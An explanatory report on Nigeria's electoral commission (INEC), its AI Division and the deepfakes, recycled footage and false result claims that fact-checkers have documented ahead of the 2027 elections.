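# Nigeria's electoral commission and its AI unit against deepfakes before the 2027 elections

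## What is INEC, and what will Nigerians vote on in early 2027?

The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) is the federal body that runs Nigeria's national and state elections. It keeps the voters' register, publishes the lists of candidates, staffs the polling units and declares the winners. On 16 January 2027 it will hold a presidential election. In November 2026 its chairman, Joash Amupitan, announced a unit to detect deepfakes before that vote. Deepfakes are video, images or sound that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The press calls the group the AI unit, but it is officially the AI Division of INEC's Information and Communication Technology Department. The harm a deepfake can do on election night depends partly on the commission's own procedure, which leaves some gaps that false claims can fill, and partly on how many Nigerians believe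 INEC when it corrects a false claim.

### Who runs the commission

Nigeria's 1999 constitution gives INEC a chairman and twelve national commissioners. The president appoints all thirteen after consulting the Council of State, an advisory body that includes former presidents and the serving state governors. The Senate must confirm each appointment. Members serve five-year terms, and the president can remove one early only with the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The president also appoints a resident electoral commissioner for each of the 36 states and for the Federal Capital Territory around Abuja, to head INEC's office there.

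Amupitan is a law professor and a Senior Advocate of Nigeria, the highest rank for a barrister there. He took office in October 2025, succeeding Mahmood Yakubu, who had led the commission for ten years and conducted the 2019 and 2023 elections. President Bola Tinubu nominated him and is now a candidate in the election whose result Amupitan will declare. The constitution creates this situation for any president who seeks a second term, which gives opponents a standing reason for suspicion. It does not guarantee the president a favorable result, however, and Goodluck Jonathan lost the presidency in 2015 in an election run by a chairman he had appointed. At a November 2026 event at the London think tank Chatham House, Amupitan rejected the suggestion that his past legal work in political disputes would compromise his impartiality, according to INEC's account, *WHY NIGERIANS SHOULD TRUST THE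 COMMISSION*. He said his loyalty was solely to the constitution and the Electoral Act.

### The two election days and the candidates

On 16 January, Nigerians will elect a president, 109 senators and 360 members of the House of Representatives. On 6 February, they will vote for state governors and state assemblies. Only 28 states will elect a governor that day, because the other eight, including Anambra, Ekiti and Osun, elect theirs on different dates.

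To win the presidency, a candidate needs the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the votes in each of two-thirds of the states. If nobody meets both conditions, there is a run-off. Because each state's result counts towards both conditions, a false figure for a single state can look more consequential than its population would suggest.

INEC cleared eighteen presidential candidates in September 2026 (Ugwu, 2026, *INEC releases final list of presidential, legislative candidates*) and posted an updated list on 31 October. Three of them dominate the coverage. Tinubu, 74, is running for the All Progressives Congress (APC), Atiku Abubakar, 79, a former vice-president, for the African Democratic Congress (ADC), and Peter Obi, a former governor of Anambra State, for the Nigeria Democratic Congress (NDC). They finished in that order in 2023, with about 37, 29 and 25 percent of the vote,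 though Atiku and Obi were then running for other parties. Oluseyi Makinde, the governor of Oyo State, and Donald Duke, a former governor of Cross River, are also running (Olawuyi, 2026, *INEC Releases Final List Of Presidential Candidates For 2027 Election*).

The electorate has grown with each election cycle. Fabunmi's *2027* (2026) gives 84,004,084 registered voters before the 2019 elections and 93,469,008 before the 2023 elections. The register for 2027 reached 103 million, then shrank when INEC began removing duplicate and invalid entries. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), Amupitan told the political parties on 1 December 2026 that the register stood at about 100 million, with the final version due on 15 December.

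Far fewer people than that will vote, if the last election is a guide. Turnout in 2023 was 27 percent, or roughly 25 million people. TechCabal Insights' *Four Insights from the Citizen Report on Nigeria’s 2027 Election* calls this the lowest in the country's democratic history. Because so many registered voters are undecided each time about whether to vote, a lie that just keeps people at home has a large potential audience.

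### The path of one vote

Nigeria has about 177,000 polling units, many of them a table and a ballot box in a schoolyard or on a street corner. When a voter arrives with her permanent voter card, an official finds her record on the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS), a handheld device that checks her fingerprint or, if that fails, her face. This step is called accreditation, and the device counts everyone who passes it. If a polling unit reports more votes than accredited voters, which is called over-voting, INEC can cancel its result.

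She then marks a paper ballot with her thumb beside a party's logo and drops it in the box. No machine records her choice. A false claim aimed at this stage would have to reach her earlier in the day, such as a message that the devices in her ward have broken down or that voting has moved to another date.

When voting ends, the presiding officer counts the ballots aloud in front of the party agents and anyone else watching. The officer writes each party's total by hand on Form EC8A, the polling unit's result sheet, and signs it. The agents countersign and take copies. The officer then photographs the sheet with the BVAS and sends the picture to the INEC Result Viewing Portal (IReV), a public website. INEC's *Innovations in Electoral Technology* (2025), the commission's own history of its systems, describes IReV as a platform for viewing polling-unit results in real time.

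Form EC8A is easy to forge because it is a printed sheet with handwritten figures. Anyone can check a suspect sheet by looking up the polling unit on IReV and comparing it with the photograph there. A national total is harder to check because IReV does not add up the results. A party or newsroom that wants a running count has to transcribe tens of thousands of sheets itself, and on election night most readers cannot tell a careful partial tally from an invented one.

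Meanwhile, the paper forms are carried by hand through a process Nigerians call collation. Presidential results go to a ward centre, then to the local government area, the state and finally Abuja. At each level, an officer adds up the results from the level below and records the totals on a new form. The INEC chairman is the returning officer for the presidential election and declares the winner once the last state has reported. In 2023, Nigerians voted on 25 February and heard the declaration early on 1 March.

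Those days of waiting are the best opportunity for a false claim, because millions of people want a result and INEC, the only body entitled to announce one, has not yet done so. At the meeting that allAfrica covered, Amupitan told the parties that fake websites had released "results" even for INEC's rehearsal of accreditation and voting on 28 November 2026, when no office was at stake.

### What failed in 2023

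Before the 2023 election, INEC promised that the public would see polling-unit results on IReV as officers uploaded them, but this did not happen for the presidential race. Arizona State University's *Country Profile* of Nigeria, which the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA prepared with the commission, attributes the failure to a configuration error in the system behind the portal, which also became slow and unstable. National Assembly results from the same polling units were uploaded that day, so to many voters the failure looked deliberate. The configuration-error explanation relies largely on INEC's own account, because International IDEA drew mainly on interviews with the commission's experts, supported by internal documents and public sources.

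Collation continued without the uploads because it relied on the paper forms. But while officials in Abuja were announcing state totals, citizens could not check them by adding up the polling-unit results on the portal. Atiku and Obi challenged Tinubu's victory in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in October 2023, finding that the failure to upload results was not grounds for annulling the election.

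Poor mobile signals also delayed accreditation by BVAS that day, according to *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report republished by allAfrica. Amupitan told the Chatham House audience that some of the sheets that did reach IReV in 2023 had inaccurate figures or showed over-voting. He also said that an audit after the election had traced the worst problems with results to the collation centres, not the polling units. If the audit is right, a complete set of photographs on IReV in 2027 would mainly help outsiders catch discrepancies at collation, but would not by itself prevent them. INEC has since changed the devices and the checks on results.

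### How far Nigerians trust INEC

According to INEC's account of the event, Amupitan said 2023 did the commission's standing "damage so large that the Commission has not yet fully recovered from it". Surveys support his view, although the decline started earlier. Afrobarometer, a research network that polls across Africa, found before the 2023 vote that 23 percent of Nigerians trusted INEC "somewhat" or "a lot", down 12 points from 2017, according to its *Nigerians want competitive elections but don’t trust the electoral commission*.

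In the network's next round, the figure was 16 percent, and 83 percent said they trusted INEC just a little or not at all. Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland (2026), in *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies*, compared this with answers from 36 other countries. The average level of trust was 38 percent, and only Comoros ranked below Nigeria. Nigerians also thought less of the elections themselves. In the earlier survey, 56 percent called the 2019 election generally free and fair, but only 43 percent said so of the 2023 election, and 55 percent disagreed.

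These are still Afrobarometer's latest figures on INEC, but they are older than their publication date suggests. Afrobarometer's *Nigerians favour open trade* (2026) notes that interviewers spoke to 1,600 Nigerian adults in June and July 2024, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. That was more than a year before Amupitan took over, so the 16 percent reflects opinion of the commission under his predecessor.

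The best evidence for his own tenure comes from Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civic organisation that has run three rounds of a voter survey ahead of 2027. In September 2026 it questioned 2,470 people, most of them by telephone, and 34 percent said they were confident in INEC. *Nigeria* (2026), a Premium Times report carried by allAfrica, puts the figure at 45 percent in each of the two earlier rounds, so confidence fell by 11 points as the election drew closer. The 34 percent does not show a recovery from Afrobarometer's 16 percent, because the two organisations asked different questions and reached people in different ways.

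In the same survey, 49 percent of respondents trusted the election technology, meaning accreditation and IReV, but only 34 percent trusted INEC, which operates it. Respondents who thought the government was performing well were more likely to trust INEC than those who were dissatisfied. If INEC denies a fake, opposition supporters are therefore likely to be the least convinced, and they are also the people most inclined to believe a story about rigging in the government's favour.

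Surveys about the election more broadly have found similar results. About 37 percent of Nigerians expect the 2027 elections to be free and fair, according to figures from the polling firm NOIPolls reported in THISDAY's *NOIPOLLS* (2026). A report by the campaign group CAPPA found that 36.9 percent trust the process, although 76 percent intend to vote, according to Olabiyi's summary in *88% of Nigerians fear electoral violence ahead of 2027 polls* (2026).

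### Four kinds of false material

Nigerian officials and journalists often use "deepfake" or "AI" for almost anything false that circulates online, but a method that exposes one kind of falsehood may be useless against another.

One example of a deepfake would be a video of Amupitan at the podium in Abuja declaring a winner on the Sunday after the vote, when he had not declared one. Deepfakes can also be audio only. A cloned voice is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, as in a WhatsApp voice note where a candidate seems to tell supporters that he has withdrawn. A listener on a cheap phone can judge it by little except whether it sounds like him.

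Recycled footage is genuine old or foreign material that someone passes off as current. For example, someone might share a 2019 clip of thugs carrying off a ballot box with a caption placing it in Lagos this morning. Because the footage involves no AI, software that looks for traces of AI generation will find none, and the way to expose it is to find the original.

In a coordinated campaign, many accounts spread a message together while hiding their connection. Suppose one office runs three hundred accounts on X, each posing as an ordinary voter, and all of them post the same invented vote total for Kano State within an hour. The post may be plain text, with no image or recording to examine, so the only sign that the accounts aren't separate voters is the pattern across them.

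## What did INEC announce, and is the unit new?

INEC made an announcement about its AI Division on 25 November 2026, at a summit in Abuja hosted by the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID), a Nigerian organisation that runs the fact-checking project Dubawa. Amupitan's chief press secretary, Adedayo Oketola, spoke on his behalf. Premium Times reported the speech under a headline that began "INEC Sets Up AI Unit", and allAfrica republished the story.

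The unit was not new. INEC had approved it eighteen months earlier, on 22 May 2025, when Mahmood Yakubu was still chairman. INEC had also mentioned it in at least two other speeches that autumn.

The earlier approval date means Nigerians can reasonably expect more of the division. A unit created in late November would have had 52 days before the presidential vote to hire people, choose software and test it. The AI Division has had a year and a half since it was approved, long enough to have tested a tool and kept a record of cases. But INEC has not said when the division started work on deepfakes.

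### The decision of May 2025

INEC's commissioners approved the division at a regular weekly meeting, and Sam Olumekun, who then chaired the commission's information and voter education committee, announced it the same day. According to Oloniruha's *INEC creates AI division to harness elections*, he explained the decision by citing several recent conferences on AI that INEC had attended with other African electoral commissions. The commissions were worried that people would use AI to spread fake news or manipulate content online, but they also wanted to use it themselves, for example to make decisions from data, spot risks, automate voter services and plan the delivery of election materials.

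Olumekun said the division would help INEC "harness the positive aspects of AI and mitigate its negative impact on elections", so false content was one of the motives from the start. But most of the tasks he listed were administrative: coordinating INEC's spending on technology, managing risk, engaging voters and using predictive analytics. He also promised "intelligent safeguards", a vague term, and did not mention deepfakes or cloned voices.

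He described the decision as a reform that needed only administrative action by the commission. That made it quick to adopt, but it also gave the division no legal powers beyond those INEC already had.

### The division's place in INEC

The fullest public description of the AI Division is in a profile of INEC on Arizona State University's website, for which International IDEA consulted sources in March 2026. The division is one of four in the Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Department. The others handle general IT, network communications and management information systems. The AI Division advises the whole commission and is responsible for governing INEC's use of AI, coordinating investment in it and providing expertise to other departments.

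An AI project begins when a department describes an operational problem. The division then drafts a proposal covering what the system would do, what it must not do and any legal or ethical risks. The commission's committee on information technology and the voters' register reviews the proposal, and the full commission must approve it before work begins. INEC has also proposed a separate ethics committee, which would include civil society representatives, to review AI projects and receive early complaints.

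The division's plans for 2025 to 2027 include four pilot projects. One is AskINEC, a chatbot that answers voters' questions from approved INEC documents. Another would forecast how many staff and materials each polling unit needs, and a third would help INEC employees search its internal records.

The fourth, the INEC Disinformation Detection Platform, is the one relevant to election fakes. INEC wants it to scan social media and news outlets in real time, flag suspicious content, alert fact-checkers and election observers, and show trends to senior officials on a dashboard. When International IDEA described the platform, INEC was still developing it.

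Those features would help INEC notice a false claim early and pass it to someone who can check it. None of them clearly tests whether a recording is AI-made, although the promised "intelligent flagging" might. A platform that follows public posts would also miss a cloned voice shared in private WhatsApp groups until somebody reported it or posted it publicly.

The profile rests largely on INEC's own account, so it is better evidence of what the commission intends than of what works. International IDEA's *From pilot to policy* describes the profile as one of nine case studies made for an online training project with Microsoft, Arizona State University and The Elections Group, a consultancy. INEC has also discussed election security with companies including Microsoft.

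### What INEC said in 2026

Amupitan was warning about AI-driven disinformation well before the November summit. In March 2026 he told a security conference in Abuja that it was among the main threats to the elections, along with volatile social media, foreign manipulation of information and poor logistics, according to Arise TV's *INEC chairman Amupitan Warns AI Disinformation, Logistics Gaps Threaten Credible 2027 Elections*.

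On 2 September he set out a plan for answering false claims, in a speech that National Commissioner Sani Adam read for him to a conference of communication scholars. News Central's *2027 Polls* lists its five parts:

- planning technology and public communication together
- creating a rapid-response system to answer falsehoods within the same news cycle
- telling the public in advance about known weaknesses and safeguards
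- working more closely with fact-checkers, media scholars and technology platforms
- paying for continuous public education about the media

Amupitan also invited the scholars to work with INEC on detecting synthetic content, according to Arise TV's *2027 polls*. The invitation suggests that INEC did not think it had all the expertise it needed. Amupitan did not say whether the AI Division would run the rapid-response system. INEC's publicity staff work outside the ICT Department, so a correction on election night may need two departments to agree quickly on what is false and who will say so.

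The speech to the All Nigeria Editors Conference in Enugu was on 24 September. Newspapers quoted it as Amupitan's own, but Ngwakwe (2026), in *Deepfakes*, notes that Chukwuemeka Chukwu, the resident electoral commissioner for Enugu, stood in for him. THISDAY's *At Editors’ Conference, Amupitan Says INEC Deploying AI to Detect Result Errors* (2026) led with INEC's use of AI to check result records for mistakes, but it also reported that the AI Division existed and listed forgeries INEC feared. These included videos of officials announcing false results, forged letters postponing the election, doctored result sheets released just after voting, and a cloned recording of a resident electoral commissioner ordering staff to tamper with voting devices.

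Amupitan mentioned the division again on 14 October in a speech to the AI and Democracy Forum, a conference in Abuja that Yiaga Africa ran with INEC and other partners. Premium Times, in a report that allAfrica carried, put his remarks about the division under the subheading "INEC establishes AI unit", six weeks before it announced the same unit in a headline. He also talked at length about practical uses of AI, such as planning delivery routes, forecasting demand for materials, finding duplicate voters and detecting cyberattacks.

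The emphasis has therefore shifted since 2025, but it has also varied with the audience. Editors and journalists heard mostly about fakes, while the AI forum heard a good deal about vehicles and warehouses. INEC has not announced a change to the division's remit, so it is most likely as broad as it was in 2025, with deepfakes one of several jobs that take up the staff's time.

The November speech added very little about AI. Oketola named deepfakes, synthetic voices and fabricated videos, all of which INEC had covered in Enugu. He promised closer work with media organisations and fact-checkers, which was already in the plan of 2 September. He also warned that such material could keep voters at home or set off panic and communal violence, especially if a coordinated campaign spread it. He described the danger in more detail but gave no new information about INEC's ability to respond to it.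 The more concrete news that day concerned voting equipment, including about 57,000 new BVAS devices.

Amupitan returned to the subject in early December, warning that AI tools can clone voices, fabricate videos and produce synthetic documents in seconds, according to Suleiman (2026) in *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts*. In Enugu, INEC had presented such forgeries as possible attacks, but Amupitan now said that people routinely combined these tools with coordinated posting and partisan rhetoric to confuse voters about how to vote.

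Press accounts of these INEC speeches do not mention recycled footage. Inspector-General of Police Olatunji Disu and media experts gave the warning about "recycled videos" at a meeting with journalists in Lagos, which allAfrica covered on 4 December. INEC's planned platform might still detect an old clip with a false caption, since it would look for disinformation in general. But INEC has presented its work to the public mainly as a defence against AI forgeries, and a Nigerian who hears that INEC can detect deepfakes may wrongly assume that any video it has not flagged is current and genuine.

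### The roadmap, the framework and the policy

In Enugu, INEC also said it had developed an "AI Roadmap and Governance Framework". THISDAY lists its principles as human oversight, transparency and accountability, data protection, cybersecurity and public trust. Other statements point to at least two documents, and INEC had not finished one of them, though the name suggests a single finished document.

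The AI Roadmap is a work plan for 2025 to 2027. It sets out the four pilot projects and the division's remit, and it already existed when International IDEA wrote its profile.

The governance framework is a set of rules for using AI in elections. On 14 October, three weeks after the Enugu speech, Amupitan said INEC was still finalising it with help from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), a US non-profit that assists electoral commissions. He named integrity, transparency, human intervention and public auditing as its principles. Two of these closely match the September list. Public auditing was new, and it would be the most useful to outsiders if INEC kept it in the final text. According to allAfrica's summary of the forum's outcome document, INEC committed to finishing the framework and adopting a binding principle of human oversight. Participants urged INEC to publish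 the framework.

On 11 November, National Commissioner Mohammed Haruna told a PUNCH Media Foundation webinar that INEC had developed an "AI policy" but was still finalising it, and would share it with the media "very soon", according to allAfrica. He added that even the most advanced countries lacked concrete policies on AI because the technology was changing so fast. He also answered questions about AI-generated photographs in the voters' register.

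INEC has not said whether Haruna's policy and Amupitan's framework are the same document. They probably are, because both men described rules for INEC's use of AI and said within four weeks of each other that the text was unfinished. The roadmap looks like a separate, earlier document. If so, INEC had "developed" a roadmap and a draft by September.

In the meantime, INEC has rules on AI in its *Policy on Election Technology Acquisition and Deployment* (2025), which took effect on 25 September 2025, shortly before Yakubu left office. The policy requires people to verify what AI systems produce, so that automated errors do not affect election outcomes. It also requires periodic audits for bias against any group of voters, and rigorous testing of AI used for accreditation, election monitoring or collating results.

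The policy's general rules apply to all election technology, including AI. Before a new system is used nationally, INEC must test it in a real electoral setting and the commission must approve a formal report on the pilot. If the disinformation platform counts as election technology, INEC should have tried it in an actual election, such as the governorship election in Osun State on 15 August 2026, before relying on it in January. INEC has not announced such a pilot.

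The 2025 policy does not cover false material that other people make. It has no standard of evidence for declaring a video fake, no rule on who should announce it, and no remedy for someone whose genuine recording INEC wrongly rejects. The new framework could fill these gaps, but the principles Amupitan has listed are mostly about INEC's own use of AI, so completing the framework would not necessarily give the division a procedure for handling deepfakes.

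### The talks with Microsoft, Google and IFES

INEC told the editors in Enugu that it had met senior executives of Microsoft and Google. According to THISDAY, they discussed cybersecurity, protecting cloud infrastructure and reducing threats. INEC's results portal, IReV, failed in 2023, and an attack that took it offline would make forged result sheets much harder to check. But protecting a website is a different task from detecting deepfakes, and INEC did not say that either company had agreed to supply a detector.

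If one did, INEC's technology policy could complicate the arrangement. The policy requires election systems and data to be kept on equipment the commission owns, and allows cloud-based or third-party systems only with the commission's approval. INEC could grant that approval, but it would be another step to complete before 16 January.

Microsoft made a more specific promise at the October forum. It said it would load INEC's final list of candidates into its systems to help restrict misleading synthetic images of them. This might stop Microsoft's image generators from producing a picture of Atiku in handcuffs, but it would not prevent voice cloning, or images made with another company's tool or with open software on a private computer. The promise covers candidates, so it would not obviously protect Amupitan or INEC's state commissioners, whose faces and voices INEC expects forgers to use.

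The discussions with IFES covered training, risk management and the responsible use of AI. IFES has the clearest role of the three because it is helping INEC write the governance framework, and it also works with the commission on cybersecurity. At a 2026 INEC workshop on the subject, its country director, Seray Jah, reaffirmed what Leadership called a long-standing partnership. This work does not include checking suspect videos for INEC on election night.

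At the October forum, INEC also proposed an Electoral Information Integrity Coalition, in which media organisations, editors, fact-checkers, civil society groups and telecommunications operators would respond together to election disinformation. The coalition could reach many more people than the AI Division can alone, but it was only a proposal as of the forum's report that month.

### What INEC has not disclosed

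INEC does not appear to have published the basic facts needed to judge the division's capacity. The table lists each missing fact with the closest information available.

| Missing fact | Closest public information |
|---|---|
| Who heads the division | Commissioners and the chairman's press secretary have spoken about it, but they have not named its head. |
| Number and skills of staff | The roadmap says INEC intends to expand the division's capacity, but gives no public figure. |
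| Budget | In early September INEC was still waiting for all of its election technology money, according to News Central. It gave no separate sum for the division. |
| Detection tools | INEC was developing a disinformation platform when International IDEA profiled it. It has not announced a launch or named any deepfake-detection software. |
| Error rates | The 2025 policy requires testing of AI used in election monitoring, but INEC has released no results for a deepfake detector. |
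| Number of cases handled | INEC has publicised individual investigations, but no total. |

The error rates matter most to anyone deciding whether to believe INEC's verdict on a recording. A detector can pass a fake or reject a genuine recording, and the second error could be especially damaging if the recording showed real misconduct by an official. Without the rates of both errors, a voter cannot know how much to trust an INEC denial.

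In April 2026, INEC said a forensic cybersecurity investigation had found that Amupitan had no account on X and that posts attributed to him were fabricated as part of a coordinated campaign. *INEC chair* (Ajayi, 2026) reports that Oketola issued this finding after weeks of controversy. INEC can evidently commission or carry out a technical investigation, but that pace would be far too slow to counter a false declaration of the presidential result. The investigation also concerned who owned an account and whether posts were authentic, so it is weak evidence of how well INEC can examine a cloned voice.

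Some secrecy may be reasonable, because a forger who knew which detector INEC used could test a video against it and keep altering the file until it passed. INEC told International IDEA that it favours "guided transparency", which means explaining what its systems do and publishing independent test results while withholding technical details that an attacker could exploit. This could justify keeping a detector's name confidential, but it does not explain the lack of a staff figure or a budget, and INEC has said it would publish test results.

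## What false material has already circulated in Nigerian politics?

Nigerian fact-checkers have documented AI fakes of all three leading presidential candidates. But among the claims they checked during Osun State's August 2026 governorship election, old footage and false captions were much more common than AI fakes. In several of the year's best-known cases, the only evidence that AI was involved is a claim by a politician, a party or angry users on X.

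### The 2023 campaign

An audio recording in which Atiku seemed to discuss plans to rig the election spread hours before voting began in February 2023, when there was almost no time to check it. According to Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria's 2027 elections*, fact-checkers and forensic analysts later concluded that someone had pieced it together from his earlier speeches. They cited mismatched voices, unnatural pauses and altered background sound. Dubawa calls the recording a deepfake, but those findings fit ordinary audio editing at least as well as voice cloning.

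Other fakes that year included videos of Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump endorsing Obi. Dubawa attributes them mainly to enthusiastic supporters with loose ties to his campaign. A party may not have made or ordered a fake that helps it, which makes it hard to hold the party responsible.

### AI fakes of the candidates since 2024

In March 2024, an X user posted a 12-second clip in which Tinubu appeared to promise petrol at 100 naira a litre by the end of August. Someone had put a false voice over footage from an economic forum in February 2023. The clip had 91,200 views by July 2025, and at least some commenters thought it was real.

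In July 2025, on the day Obi denied ever meeting Sani Abacha, the general who ruled Nigeria from 1993 to 1998, an X account posted a picture of the two men having tea. It drew about 134,000 views in eight days. Dubawa and the news service PRNigeria found that it was AI-generated. A similar picture showed Tinubu having tea with Abacha. Obi's supporters blamed Atiku's followers, and one commenter blamed a whole ethnic group. No one has shown who made either image.

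A fake can also matter to an election without showing a candidate. In June 2025, days after gunmen killed more than 100 people in Yelwata, in Benue State, a fake video styled as a news broadcast showed soldiers guarding cattle there. The presenter said the army put cows before human lives. The video had already spread on WhatsApp and Telegram by the time PRNigeria debunked it.

Labels have not reliably prevented confusion. In February 2026, a creator posted an AI video of Tinubu answering Trump about Nnamdi Kanu, a jailed separatist leader, with a caption saying it was fictional. Dubawa's *Despite disclaimer, AI video of Tinubu responding to Trump misleads many* (2026) reports 95,000 views by 21 February and comments from people who believed Tinubu had promised to free Kanu. These people either missed the caption or ignored it, though their comments are not enough to estimate what share of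 viewers were fooled.

An image of a newspaper page appeared to show Atiku making promises about rents. Dubawa's *Newspaper images showing Atiku's promises on rents, AI-generated* found no credible outlet that had reported the promises and no mention of them on his X account. One Facebook user had already noticed that the page carried the logo of the PDP, a party Atiku has left.

A more recent image falsely showed Tinubu at the podium of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Ewuji (2026), writing for the fact-checking organisation Africa Check in *Doctored Image Falsely Shows Nigerian President Bola Tinubu*, reported that he had not attended and that Vice-President Kashim Shettima had represented Nigeria. Ewuji called the image doctored, which could mean either AI or ordinary photo editing.

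### The fake Tinubu voice notes

The best-documented AI fake of 2026 was made from a genuine video. On 26 May, Martins Otse, an activist and commentator known as VeryDarkMan, posted an Instagram video in which he played an old campaign clip of Tinubu telling Nigerians not to vote for him a second time if he failed to give them electricity. Someone then kept the opening of Otse's video, replaced the campaign clip with three voice notes in a voice like Tinubu's, and circulated the result. In the voice notes, the speaker says he does not want to end the country's insecurity because his party needs it to raise election money. He also says he asked Obi to step down and will make the insecurity worse for people in the South-East.

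Bayo Onanuga, Tinubu's adviser on information, mistook the edited video for Otse's own work and called for his prosecution on 27 May. The International Centre for Investigative Reporting, a Nigerian newsroom, compared the two versions in *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored 'Tinubu audio'* and found that Otse's original did not contain the voice notes. An AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria*, still names Otse as the person who circulated the audio.

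Finding the original proved that someone had inserted the voice notes, but not that the voice was fake. To check the voice, Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM's purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) compared the notes with two genuine speeches. The voice notes were fast and smooth, without Tinubu's usual pauses or audible breaths, and one sentence broke off mid-word before the pitch changed. Dubawa then ran each voice note through a detector made by the company Hiya. They scored 45, 2 and 48 out of 100 for authenticity, while the genuine speeches scored 97 and 77. Scores of 45 and 48 would be weak evidence by themselves, but they are stronger evidence when combined with the genuine speeches' higher scores, the broken sentence and the inserted audio.

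It is unclear how many people heard the audio. One TikTok copy had only 211 likes and 25 shares by 29 May, but other copies were on X, Facebook and WhatsApp, and no one has published a total. Onanuga's accusation probably brought the recording to many people who would never have seen that TikTok post.

About a week after the video appeared, Onanuga announced that police had arrested a man in Benin City who, he said, had made the audio (Opanuga, 2026, *Police Arrest Man Behind AI-Generated Tinubu Voice*). Onanuga gave no details of the evidence or charges and said the police would issue a statement. He had already accused the wrong person once, so his announcement alone does not establish who made the audio.

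### Two AI claims that nobody has independently confirmed

In January 2026, a video spread in which Florence Ajimobi, the widow of a former governor of Oyo State, seemed to say that the APC would treat the state's 2027 governorship election as a war and use money and federal power to win. QED.NG's *It was AI-generated, Florence Ajimobi disowns viral video on Oyo 2027 election* reports her denial. She said in a statement that a digital forensic review had found the video was a deepfake, made by using AI to change her lip movements and voice.

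She may well be right, but no fact-checker appears to have tested the video, and the news report does not identify the reviewer or the method. If someone altered real footage of her, an original with different words should exist, and publishing it would be much better evidence than an anonymous review. Without it, readers have only her word, and a politician caught on a genuine recording could issue the same denial.

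The APC made the second claim on 15 August, the day of the Osun governorship election. Kola Olabisi, a party spokesman, said that members and supporters of the rival Accord Party were circulating AI-generated results in a coordinated operation. Peoples Gazette's *Accord Party, Adeleke's supporters circulating AI-generated governorship results* (2026) quotes his argument that only INEC may declare results, but includes no example of an AI-generated result sheet and reports no test of one. His argument would make any unofficial tally improper, even an honest one compiled from party agents' copies of the result sheets.

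Accord's side seems to have kept its own tally. At 1:06 a.m. on 16 August, an X user congratulated the governor, Ademola Adeleke, on a victory reported by the "Imole Situation Room", which shares its name with Adeleke's Imole campaign. INEC later declared him the winner. A tally by his side could plausibly explain some of the early results without any AI, though it does not rule out forged sheets. The Osun fact-checks described below did not examine the APC's allegation. The closest they came was checking a false claim that the APC's candidate had won, posted while officials were still counting.

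### What fact-checkers found in Osun

The Osun checks are useful because they cover many claims about one election over a few days, not just the year's most striking fakes. Dubawa and its partners in the Nigerian Fact-Checkers' Coalition published five checks in the two days before the vote (full set in Dubawa, 2026), thirteen on voting day in Dubawa's *#OsunDecides2026* (2026), and three the day after. CDD Fact Check, a project of the Centre for Democracy and Development, published two, one of them on a video that the coalition also examined. Together, the checks cover 22 separate claims.

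| What the fact-checkers found | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made or digitally altered images | 1 | Donald Trump observing the election in the town of Ede |
| Genuine images from another time or place | 5 | The 2022 declaration of the winner; a shooting in Ondo State in 2024 |
| Apparently genuine local footage with a false or unsupported caption | 3 | A polling official's corrected mistake, presented as the theft of 160 votes |
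| False or misleading statements that did not depend on doctored or misused images | 6 | The governor had joined forces with a rival; the APC's candidate had won |
| True or partly true | 7 | Police had arrested 146 people at a lawmaker's home |

Of the 15 claims that were false, misleading or unsupported, eight misused genuine images and one involved AI. A deepfake detector would have helped with at most one of the 15.

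The AI case was also among the least believable. An X user posted images purporting to show Trump in Ede as an international observer. The coalition found no credible report of such a visit, and White House posts showed Trump at engagements in the US. A detection tool gave a 100 percent probability that the images were computer-generated or digitally modified. That result doesn't distinguish between the two, so even this one case might be ordinary editing rather than AI.

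Recycled footage was more convincing because it showed real events. A TikTok user posted a video of a returning officer declaring Adeleke the winner. Adeleke did win in 2026, but Dubawa traced the video to his previous victory, in 2022. The officer in the video was Oluwatoyin Ogundipe, whereas Joshua Ogunwole announced the 2026 result. INEC has warned about forged videos of officials declaring false results, but someone could attempt the same deception with a real declaration from an earlier year.

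The user who congratulated Adeleke at 1:06 a.m. attached another video from 2022, which supposedly showed him reacting to the news. State officials were still adding up the results, so the post announced a winner before INEC did. The video had 297,000 views when CDD Fact Check's *Does video show moment Gov. Adeleke reacted to declaration* (2026) examined it. The clip of the 2024 shooting, which a user said took place at a polling station in Ilesa, had more than 54,000 views, according to CDD Fact Check's *Does video show shooting scene in Ilesa East LGA* (2026).

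In another case, a genuine video of a woman handing out cash spread two days before the vote, with the claim that an APC candidate's wife was buying votes. She was the wife of a different APC candidate, Ahmed Wadada, who is running for governor of Nasarawa, hundreds of kilometres away. A local outlet had reported the payments as part of an empowerment programme for women.

The count does not measure the share of Nigerian election falsehoods that involve AI. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and on a busy voting day they may favour those they can settle quickly with a phone call or a reverse image search. They could have missed a cloned voice in a private group, since only two of the 22 claims came from WhatsApp. Osun is also just one state, with about 2.3 million registered voters, and the presidential election will give forgers a much larger audience and more reason to spend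 money.

Sorting the claims also took some judgement, because the final version of the voting-day page gives no explicit verdict on several of them, although an earlier version from Dubawa marked the first two as incorrect. Moving a few claims between rows would not change the main result, because only one of the 22 involved any sign of AI.

### Exaggerated campaign crowds

Dubawa's assistant editor, Lois Ugbede, told Deutsche Welle in November 2026 that parties were already using inflated crowds to suggest large followings. But in the cases fact-checkers have confirmed, people mostly passed off one real crowd as another.

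On 30 August, a Facebook page called Grassroot Alliance Movement posted a video of young people chanting Obi's name while Senator Ned Nwoko supposedly campaigned for Atiku in Delta State. It had more than 59,000 views within five days. The chant was real, but the video was three years old. Dubawa's *Video of crowd chanting 'Obi' during PDP campaign from 2023* (2026) used the verification tool InVID to find a copy posted in 2023, when Nwoko was campaigning for his own Senate seat.

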